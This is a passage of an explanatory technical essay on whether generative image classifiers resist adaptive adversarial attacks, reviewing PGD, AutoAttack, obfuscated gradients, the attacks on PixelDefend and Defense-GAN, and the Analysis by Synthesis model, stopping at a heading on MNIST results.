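# Are generative classifiers robust to attacks that adapt to how they classify?

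## Generative classifiers, adversarial attacks and what a failed attack shows

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures but can fail badly on deliberately altered ones, which researchers call adversarial examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors noticed that a change too small to see can switch a network's label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large network mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step on a 256-level brightness scale.

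Most proposed defences keep the ordinary network and either retrain it or filter its inputs. Generative classifiers instead learn what the pictures of each class look like and pick the class that fits the input best. Several have kept much of their accuracy under attacks that defeat ordinary networks. These models may have few adversarial examples close to ordinary pictures, or the attacks may have missed the ones that exist.

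### Norms, threat models and attacks

MNIST is a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly use three norms to measure how far an altered image is from the original. L0 is the number of altered pixels. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

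Changing one pixel from black to white has size 1 in the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 784 in L0, 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞, so it is the larger change under L0 and L2 but the smaller one under L∞. The choice of norm can therefore decide whether a defence looks good. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the most successful defence of the time, which was trained against L∞ changes, was fooled by L2 and L0 changes as small as those that fool an undefended network.

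A claim of robustness has to name a norm and a bound on it, written ε. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is 8/255 in L∞, so no colour value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255. The norm and bound are part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong label (a targeted attack). Researchers who attack a defence to test its claims must also stay within the bound. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected the attack results in an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size.

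The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as knowing the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of any randomness, but not the particular random draws made at test time. The assumption follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public.

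With white-box access an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label y, and its gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises it fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in that direction. For the L∞ norm, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update rule as

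xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

where α is the step size, sign keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, and Proj clips each pixel back to within ε of its original value. Take ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. A pixel that starts at 0.50 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and there it stops. Attackers usually begin at a random point inside the permitted range and restart several times.

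PGD became a standard attack because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which ran it from 100,000 random starting points per image. The paper argued that a network that resists PGD resists every attack that relies on gradients alone. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L∞. The 2017 argument doesn't cover attacks that don't use the target's gradients, which fall into three main families.

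A transfer attack computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. A score-based attack uses the target's class probabilities to estimate the gradient numerically, by making small changes to the input. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. The best known, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the border between classes towards the original. Such attacks need many queries, but Carlini and colleagues point out that they are harder for a defence to block by accident. Randomised models are the main exception, since randomness interferes with most gradient-free methods. An attacker with gradients should generally do better than one without, so when a gradient-free attack does better, Carlini and colleagues take it as strong evidence of gradient masking. This means that the model's gradients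 are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist.

AutoAttack combines several of these ideas. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost exactly 0, and a computer rounds it to 0. One CIFAR-10 model still classified 79.67% of its test images correctly under a PGD variant with this loss, but 40.22% under the full set of attacks. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predicted label. Generative classifiers may well have the same problem, because their raw scores are log-probabilities summed over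 hundreds of pixels and the gaps between classes can be very wide.

AutoAttack runs PGD with an automatically adjusted step size, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a loss that does not flatten when the model's outputs are rescaled. It adds FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change, and Square Attack, a score-based random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined score can be much lower than the score from any one attack. If one attack fools 30 images out of 100 and another fools 30 different ones, each alone gives a score of 70%, but together they give 40%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim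 that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Classification with Bayes' rule

An ordinary image network is a discriminative classifier: it maps an input x straight to p(y|x), the probability of each class y. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), how likely the input is among pictures of class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The prior p(y) is the share of class y in the data. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class the classifier picks.

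Suppose a model must decide whether an image shows a 3 or an 8. The likelihood of a whole image is tiny, so we use its natural logarithm. If log p(x|3) is −100, log p(x|8) is −103 and both digits are equally common, the image is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be a 3 as an 8, and p(3|x) is 20/21, or about 95%. If 8s were fifty times as common as 3s, this prior would lower p(3|x) to about 29%, and the model would choose 8. With equal priors, an attacker who wants the label "8" has to close the gap of 3 between the two log-likelihoods.

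For a patch of television static, the same model's two values might be −900 and −903. Bayes' rule again gives the 3 a probability of 95%, because dividing by p(x) cancels whatever the classes have in common. But the model has also computed that the input is very improbable under both classes, which a discriminative network never computes. The classifier benefits from this only if its designer builds in a way to use it. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, reject inputs whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold. Schott and colleagues instead add a constant to each class's score, which pulls the probabilities towards equality when no class fits.

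### Why researchers expected more robustness

Much of the appeal of generative classifiers is that they can detect unusual inputs. Schott and colleagues argue that one has little control over how an ordinary network handles inputs far from its training data, whereas generative models learn the distribution of their inputs and can "gauge their confidence accordingly". With a model of each class, one can also check that an image's content matches its label, for example that an image labelled "bus" contains the features of a bus.

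Li and colleagues link their own version to the "off-manifold" conjecture. Natural images of a class occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and the conjecture holds that adversarial examples lie well away from it. If an attacker alters a cat picture until a classifier labels it "dog", either the picture has become ambiguous or a perfect generative model would give it an unusually low likelihood as a dog.

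More recently, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argued in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that a discriminative network can meet its training objective using a few cues, such as the background behind a bird, while a generative one has to model the entire input. They tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On the group of images where accuracy was lowest, their generative classifier scored 79.4% and no discriminative method reached 33%. The result is impressive, but the test did not include adversarial attacks. The paper also cites earlier findings that robustness to adversarial examples does not carry over to distribution shifts of this kind, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring either kind of robustness from the other.

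The argument assumes a perfect model, one that gives the true p(x|y). In practice an attacker faces an estimate, which may be wrong on exactly the inputs an attacker looks for. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (2020) notes in its review of earlier work that generative models can give surprisingly high likelihoods to inputs quite unlike their training data. It adds that fully generative classifiers of that period reached satisfying accuracy only on MNIST. Li and colleagues report less than 50% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for two of their own.

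### Three ways to compute p(x|y)

Many generative models produce an image from a compact code, the latent variable z, which a decoder network turns into pixels. The exact likelihood of an image is an average over every possible code, which is infeasible to compute, so designers use the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead. The ELBO measures how well the decoder reproduces the image from a chosen set of codes, minus a penalty for choosing codes that are unlikely under the model. It never exceeds the true log-likelihood but may be far below it. An attacker can therefore target a classifier that compares ELBOs either by making the image a worse example of its class, or by leaving the true likelihood roughly unchanged and making the ELBO a less accurate estimate of it.

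The fastest way to choose codes is with an encoder network, which computes suitable ones from the image in a single pass. The deep Bayes classifier of Li and colleagues draws ten codes per class and averages over them. Every step is differentiable, so PGD runs on it without modification. But the encoder, like other neural networks, is vulnerable to small changes in the image, which can make it produce bad codes for the correct class. Schott and colleagues dropped the encoder at test time for this reason.

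The ABS model replaces the encoder with a search. For every input and every class, it runs gradient descent over z to find the code that best explains the image. This optimisation-based inference leaves no encoder to mislead and no convenient gradient for the attacker to use. The label now depends on the result of an inner loop, and differentiating through a long loop tends to produce gradients that vanish or explode, one of the forms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues describe. If the search picks the best of many starting points, a tiny change in the image can also make it jump to a different code. The attacker can instead hold each code fixed where the search left it and differentiate only the simple comparison between the image and its reconstruction. This shortcut gives the exact gradient if the search has found the best code and that code is unique.

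Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, offer a third method. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. To score a class, the classifier adds random noise ν to the input at strength t, asks the network to predict that noise on the assumption that the image belongs to class y, and records the squared error. Averaged over many draws, the error yields an ELBO, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, write as

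log p(x|y) ≥ −E[ w · ‖ν̂(xₜ, t, y) − ν‖² ] + C

Here xₜ is the noised image, ν̂ the network's prediction, w a weight that depends on t, and C a small constant. The class with the lowest average error wins. Gradients exist at every point of this calculation, but each one requires many passes through a large network, and they are noisy because each draw of ν gives a different answer. An attacker therefore has to average over draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). An evaluator with limited computing time may stop the attack too early.

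### Upper bounds and useless gradients

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within ε. Measuring it exactly would require checking every permitted change to every image, so researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can run the model on the altered image and check the label. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists or that the attack missed one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry because one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

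*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on new data, but the loss under attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, making the model look more robust than it is. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change below a given size alters the prediction, gives a lower bound on robustness, and only for the inputs it covers.

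A toy example shows that two models with the same PGD score can differ widely in robustness. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, and let s be the average change to a pixel as a fraction of ε, so that s runs from −1 to 1. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival, so that the model errs when the margin is below zero. Model A has margin 2 − s and model B has margin 2 − 3s. Model C rounds each pixel to a grid with spacing ε/4, on which the original image lies, and then applies model B. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) used this kind of rounding function because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

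| Model | Gradient | Margin where PGD stops | Lowest margin within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | non-zero | 1 | 1 |
| B | non-zero | −1 | −1 |
| C | zero almost everywhere | about 2 | −1 |

On A and B, PGD pushes every pixel up to the limit. On C the gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged from its starting point. Random restarts do not help, because the average of 784 random changes is very close to zero, and it would have to be about thirty standard deviations away to reach the region where C errs. If all test images behave like this one, PGD gives both A and C a robust accuracy of 100%, which is correct for A, but C's true robust accuracy is 0%.

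Other attacks can distinguish A from C. The adversarial image that PGD finds for B also fools C, so a transfer attack on C succeeds, and a decision-based attack would too. Raising the limit on changes to 3ε also separates them. PGD then defeats A, as it should any classifier once the permitted change is large enough, but still fails on C.

Attacks fail on real loss surfaces for messier reasons. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) plotted the loss around images for networks trained on adversarial examples and found sharp local curvature that sends a single gradient step in a useless direction. Croce and Hein evaluated a pair of CIFAR-10 models much like A and C. Under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a model by Carmon and co-authors scored 61.74% and one by Zhang and Wang scored 64.42%. Under the full AutoAttack, the first model dropped about two points to 59.53% and the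 second dropped to 36.64%, so the PGD test alone had ranked them in the wrong order.

AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy just as much. Zhang and colleagues examined a discriminative network that combines predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of the image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 61.8%. It fell to 10.9% when they averaged gradients over the defence's randomness and computed their attacks on a copy without the step that masked the gradients. A check that takes less work had already suggested that the original evaluation was too weak. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time.

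## How obfuscated gradients hid weaknesses in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted nine papers that reported robustness to white-box attacks without certifying it. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model in its own paper. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two of the seven, combine a generative model with a search that runs for every input, so they are the nearest precedents for classifiers that use optimisation-based inference.

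### How a design can spoil the gradient

A defence shatters gradients when one of its steps is not differentiable or is numerically unstable, so that the computed gradient is missing or wrong. JPEG compression, which some defenders apply to every input, does this because it rounds numbers. Uesato and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with changes of up to 2/255. Accuracy was 15% when they computed the attack on the undefended network and 0% when they estimated the gradient of the whole system numerically.

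Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a defence resizes and pads each image at random, the attacker computes the gradient for one random draw, but the classifier will use another.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence applies a computation many times over and feeds each result into the next step. To differentiate through such a loop, the attacker "unrolls" it, treating every step as one layer of a very deep network. Suppose the defence searches for the code z that minimises a reconstruction error E(x, z), using gradient descent with step size η:

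zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∂E/∂z

By the chain rule, the image x affects the next code as follows:

dzₖ₊₁/dx = Jₖ · dzₖ/dx + Bₖ, where Jₖ = I − η · ∂²E/∂z² and Bₖ = −η · ∂²E/∂z∂x

Bₖ is the direct influence of the image at step k, and every later step multiplies it by another J. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces a wide range of failed gradients to such products. Over 200 steps, an influence shrinks to less than a billionth of its size if each factor is 0.9, and grows about 190-million-fold if each factor is 1.1.

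Shrinkage doesn't necessarily ruin the gradient, because the image enters the search at every step and the recent steps still contribute. When a search converges to a single well-behaved minimum, the unrolled derivative converges to the correct one. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) gives worst-case rates for this convergence on quadratic problems. But *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) explains that the error in the derivative can grow at first, even while the search steadily improves. If a search stops after a fixed number of steps, its derivative may therefore be inaccurate even when the code it finds is good.

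Growth is harder to deal with. J stretches any direction in which E curves downwards, and the reconstruction error of an image generator is far from bowl-shaped. Metz and colleagues differentiated through a loop that trained a small network on MNIST. The resulting loss surface was smooth with few steps, but parts of it became jagged with many. In those parts the variance of the gradient grew exponentially, which made the derivatives useless for optimisation even though they were exact. They note that in such cases a gradient estimate built only from output values can be more accurate than one built from exact derivatives, although it does poorly when there are many dimensions.

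### BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation

Athalye and colleagues give one remedy for each type of obfuscated gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Suppose the defended classifier is f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessing step that changes the image only a little, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real g forwards and treats it as the identity function backwards:

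∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

If the blocked step does not resemble the identity, the attacker can replace it with any differentiable function that approximates it. BPDA defeats model C in the earlier toy example, where rounding stopped PGD. C rounds the input and then applies model B, so the attacker follows B's gradient and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, which makes C give the wrong label.

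The attack has to run PixelDefend's real preprocessing on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the preprocessing on both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely, because they were then attacking the undefended network and hoping that the result would transfer to the defended one.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging over draws described earlier, handles randomness. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so for a random transformation t:

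∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

Suppose a defence picks one of two transformations with equal probability, and the loss has slope +4 at some pixel under one and −1 under the other. The average slope is +1.5, so an attacker who averages over enough draws raises the pixel, while one who uses a single draw moves it the wrong way half the time. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this averaging method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint. With ten draws per step, EOT reduced the accuracy of one of the ICLR defences, which switches off neurons at random, to 0%. It also cut the accuracy of another from 32.8% to 0%, although that defence's designers had called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible".

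Reparameterisation avoids the loop altogether. Here g is an optimisation loop that moves the input to a new point, and the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

Suppose g moves any point in the plane to the nearest point on the unit circle by a slow iterative search. The attacker sets h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ) and varies the angle θ. Every candidate already lies on the circle, so g leaves it unchanged, and the attacker only has to differentiate f(h(θ)). The method depends on g leaving every output of h unchanged, and Defense-GAN does not meet that condition.

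### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack failed because it lacked a usable gradient. They don't claim the list covers every case.

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck in a local optimum.
- Black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the model's weights, do better than white-box ones. This is the sign of gradient masking described earlier.
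- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Blind guessing, even with 100,000 or more guesses, should not beat a search that has a direction to follow.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation does not raise the success rate. The larger set of permitted images contains the smaller one, so there should be more adversarial examples to find.

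Several of these signs were visible in the defenders' own results. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but 67% against adversarial examples transferred from a different network. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained their network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network learned less.

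The table gives the results for all nine defences, each without added adversarial training. L2 values are divided by the number of pixels.

| Defence | Type of obfuscated gradient | Dataset and bound | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG | shattered | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 5% |
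| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 15% |

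The two defences whose claims held up both train the network on adversarial examples, and neither adds a test-time step that could interfere with gradients.

### PixelDefend

PixelDefend "purifies" an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, start from the off-manifold conjecture, which implies that moving an image back towards likely images should undo the attack. They measure likelihood with a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value from the values before it:

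p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

Finding the most probable image near the input is intractable, so PixelDefend adjusts the image one value at a time. It replaces each value with the one to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, among those within 16 of the original on the 0–255 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so purification takes 3,072 sequential choices, each depending on the earlier ones.

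An undefended ResNet, a standard type of image network, correctly classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under the strongest attack at 8/255. When PixelDefend processed the images first, the ResNet correctly classified 85% of unaltered images and 46% of attacked ones. Adding adversarial training and a rule that leaves probable images unchanged raised accuracy under attack to 70%.

Song and colleagues considered whether an attacker could target the purifier and the classifier together, and gave three reasons to think this would be hard. When they unrolled the purification and attacked the whole system, the gradients vanished. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images, and the resulting images were identical to the originals. They also found that when they used a standard gradient-based optimiser to make images more likely under the PixelCNN, it usually made them less likely.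 The third reason was that they had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so a change that fools one should rarely fool the other.

The vanishing gradients and the failed optimiser show only that certain searches for adversarial examples fail. The argument from separate training is relevant to whether such examples exist, but Song and colleagues offered it as a conjecture and invited others to attack the system.

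Their own results also contain weaker versions of two of the warning signs. At 16/255, the one-step attack left 24% accuracy and the iterative attack 25%. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy was 78% whether the limit was 2/255, 8/255 or 16/255. That attack looks for the smallest change that fools the undefended network, so a looser limit makes little difference to it, and the purifier has only a tiny perturbation to remove. The constant accuracy therefore reflects the choice of attack more than the strength of the defence.

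Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as a stand-in for purification, which suits PixelDefend because a purified image looks almost the same as its input. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. They also found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

Uesato and colleagues got almost the same figure with a different attack, the score-based SPSA. It shifts every pixel up or down at random by a small amount, makes the opposite shift, and compares the two losses, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the loop. PixelDefend scored 75% under an attack transferred from the undefended network and 10% under SPSA. Neither team attacked exactly the original system, since Athalye and colleagues used a newer PixelCNN and Uesato and colleagues purified by gradient descent instead of value by value. But the two attacks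 have so little in common that their close results, 9% and 10%, are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Attacking PixelDefend did take a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues count this as a form of obscurity, since a longer attack might find still more weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues reject heavy computation as a defence, arguing that if two systems are equally vulnerable and one takes ten times as long to attack, it is no more robust than the other.

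### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN does its purifying in a latent space. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator G, which turns a random code z into an image, against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The set of all images that G can produce is the generator's manifold. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replace each input x with the closest image on that manifold and classify the replacement:

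z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖², label = f(G(z*))

Defense-GAN approximates z*, the generator input whose output is closest to the image being classified, with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points. If the generator can produce digits but not adversarial noise, the noise should be missing from its output. In the paper's MNIST tests, one defended classifier scored 98.8% under a one-step white-box attack with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and 98.9% under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack.

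Samangouei and colleagues present the difficulty of differentiating through the loop as an advantage of the method. White-box accuracy rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200, and they concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust. Their black-box results do not fit that conclusion. With the same classifier and the same perturbation limit, one-step attacks computed on substitute networks left accuracies of 93.1% and 91.4%, so attackers who knew less did better. *Fortified Networks* (2018) also treats this pattern as a sign of obfuscated gradients. On another classifier, lengthening the search from 400 to 1,600 steps raised accuracy on unaltered images from 98.7% to 99.6% but lowered it under black-box attack from 93.3% to 90.8%, which Samangouei and colleagues explain by saying that a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise. Athalye and colleagues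 add that the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on its perturbation.

Athalye and colleagues evaluated Defense-GAN twice, first as an idea and then as a working system. For the idea, they assumed a perfect projector, one that always finds the closest image on the manifold. Such a projector leaves any image of the form G(z) unchanged, so they could set x′ = G(z) and search over codes:

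minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Here ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier f misclassifies the image, and c sets its weight. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack succeeded on every image, in under a minute each. The average L2 change was 1.46 times as large as the change required to fool an undefended network. The generator's manifold contains images that look like one digit but that f classifies as another. Projecting onto the manifold leaves these images unchanged, so the defense would have 0% accuracy against this attack even with a perfect projector.

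Yet these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its gradient descent starts from random points and returns a code close to the one the attacker chose, so the generated image is slightly different. That difference can be enough to restore the correct label. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the complete system and succeeded 45% of the time, reducing accuracy to 55%. Their limit on changes to the image was not tight, since it allowed a total L2 change of about 4.0, equivalent to turning sixteen pixels from black to white.

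In 2018 a reader could have taken the 55% as evidence that searching a latent space gives partial robustness. But the search protected the classifier only by being inaccurate, and an attacker can plan for inaccuracy. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, did so in a 2019 revision of their paper. They treated the error of the search as random noise and looked for a code whose image f misreads even after small random shifts:

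maximise over z: E[ loss( f(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖) ) ], with G(z) within the permitted distance of x

where τ is random noise and σ sets the size of the shift. This is EOT applied to the search error, with 100 draws at every step. Against the version that Athalye and colleagues had tested, which ran 20,000 search steps from 20 starting points, accuracy fell from 55% to 3% under the same limit.

Accuracy fell to 5% against the original settings of 200 steps and 10 starts. The short search varies more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image. If an image counted as fooled when any of the six worked, some of that success comes from repeated tries at a randomised defence. Six independent tries that each have a 40% chance of success have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 3% figure used a single σ and is the more reliable of the two.

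The same paper describes a test that doesn't depend on how well the search works. Suppose the defence rejects any input that lies further than η from its reconstruction. If it accepts both x and an altered image within ε of x, the two reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart, whichever codes the search returned. An evaluator can therefore look for two codes whose images are that close but get different labels. If no such pair exists, the label cannot change, however bad the search is. Finding a pair doesn't prove that an attack would work, because the real search may never return those two codes. On a set of celebrity photographs, 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit received different labels from a gender classifier, but none of the images fooled the complete system. Jalal and colleagues attribute this to errors in the projection.

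An attack on any classifier that runs a search on each input can thus fail in two ways. The attacker may be unable to get a useful gradient through the search loop, or may find an image that would fool an exact search but fails because the actual search is inexact. Both failures raise the measured accuracy, and they accounted for nearly all of Defense-GAN's.

### Why these failures do not settle the case of generative classifiers

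PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are purifiers. Each cleans the image with a generative model, p(x), that doesn't model class, then passes the result to an ordinary discriminative network for classification. Later purifiers built on diffusion models have the same two parts. Both attacks exploited a weakness in the discriminative network. BPDA works on PixelDefend because the purifier barely changes the image, so the gradient of the discriminative network alone is good enough to guide the attack. The attack on Defense-GAN's manifold works because the discriminative network misclassifies some of the images that the generator G can produce.

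A generative classifier has no such network behind it. Suppose an attacker finds a code from which the generator produces a clear 3 that Defense-GAN's classifier labels an 8. A generative classifier would make the same mistake only if its model of 8s gave the image a higher likelihood than its model of 3s, and neither attack was designed to cause that. BPDA also has no single near-identity step to skip, because a generative classifier compares likelihoods and doesn't output a cleaned image. The attacker needs a different approximation, and a good one may be harder to find.

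One experiment by Uesato and colleagues comes closer to testing generative models themselves. They used a PixelCNN to detect adversarial examples by rejecting improbable images. With the threshold set to reject 1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples. They then added the PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood to the attack's objective, to find images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these, and the PixelCNN assigned them higher probability than the unaltered images. This is strong evidence that a learned model of images won't always assign adversarial examples low probability. It doesn't show that an attacker can reverse the order of two class likelihoods, because a discriminative network still chose the label, and the attack only had to make the image probable overall, not probable under the wrong class.

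## Analysis by Synthesis: a classifier that runs an optimisation for every input

Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a model Schott and colleagues proposed in 2018, runs a search like Defense-GAN's once for each class, then labels the input with the class that explains it best.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, had already built a classifier of this kind. They trained one image generator per class. To label an image, they sampled random codes for each generator, improved the best code with a standard optimiser, and picked the class whose generated image was closest to the input. They were concerned with unfamiliar inputs rather than adversarial ones. When they showed an ordinary MNIST network a mixture of digits and characters from 50 alphabets, it gave its maximum confidence to 5,644 images, including 343 characters outside its classes.

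Wang and colleagues compare their method to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an image the label of the closest training example. A generator replaces the finite training set with every image it can produce. The comparison also fits ABS and helps explain where its robustness comes from.

### How ABS labels a digit

ABS consists of ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), one for each digit. A VAE is an encoder and a decoder trained together. Schott and colleagues train each VAE only on images of its own digit, so the decoder for 3s learns to draw 3s. Each code has 8 numbers, a size they chose to reach 99% accuracy on unaltered test images.

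With the encoder set aside after training, ABS scores each class y by searching for the code z with the highest value of

ℓ(x, z) = −½‖z‖² − ‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² + constant

where G(z) is the image that the decoder for class y draws from z. The two terms correspond to those of the ELBO: the penalty on unlikely codes and the mismatch with the input x. The constant σ sets how much a mismatch counts. The score of the class, ℓ*(x), is the value at the best code z*.

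No formula gives z*, so for each class ABS tries 8,000 random codes, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size. With ten classes, labelling one image takes 80,000 random codes and 500 optimisation steps. Even so, 8,000 points are sparse in eight dimensions, where a grid with three values per dimension has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The random stage therefore gives a rough start that the descent has to refine.

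ABS then turns the ten scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = (exp(α·ℓ*_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α·ℓ*_c) + η)

This is the usual softmax formula plus a small offset η, which evens out the probabilities when no class fits. Suppose the best class's exponential term is 80 times η and the other nine terms are negligible. Its probability is then (80 + 1)/(80 + 10), or 90%, the median confidence that Schott and colleagues aimed for on ordinary digits. If the best term only equals η, the probability is 2/11, or 18%, and for television static every digit gets about 10%.

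The offset never changes which class ranks first, but it flattens the probabilities when all the terms are small. Flat probabilities give an attacker no useful gradient to follow, so the scores ℓ* are a better target.

Binary ABS uses the same trained weights as ABS but rounds every pixel to black or white before the search. It also multiplies each class's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy. Rounding suits MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white already, but it greatly affects robustness, so the two models need separate treatment.

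### Results on MNIST

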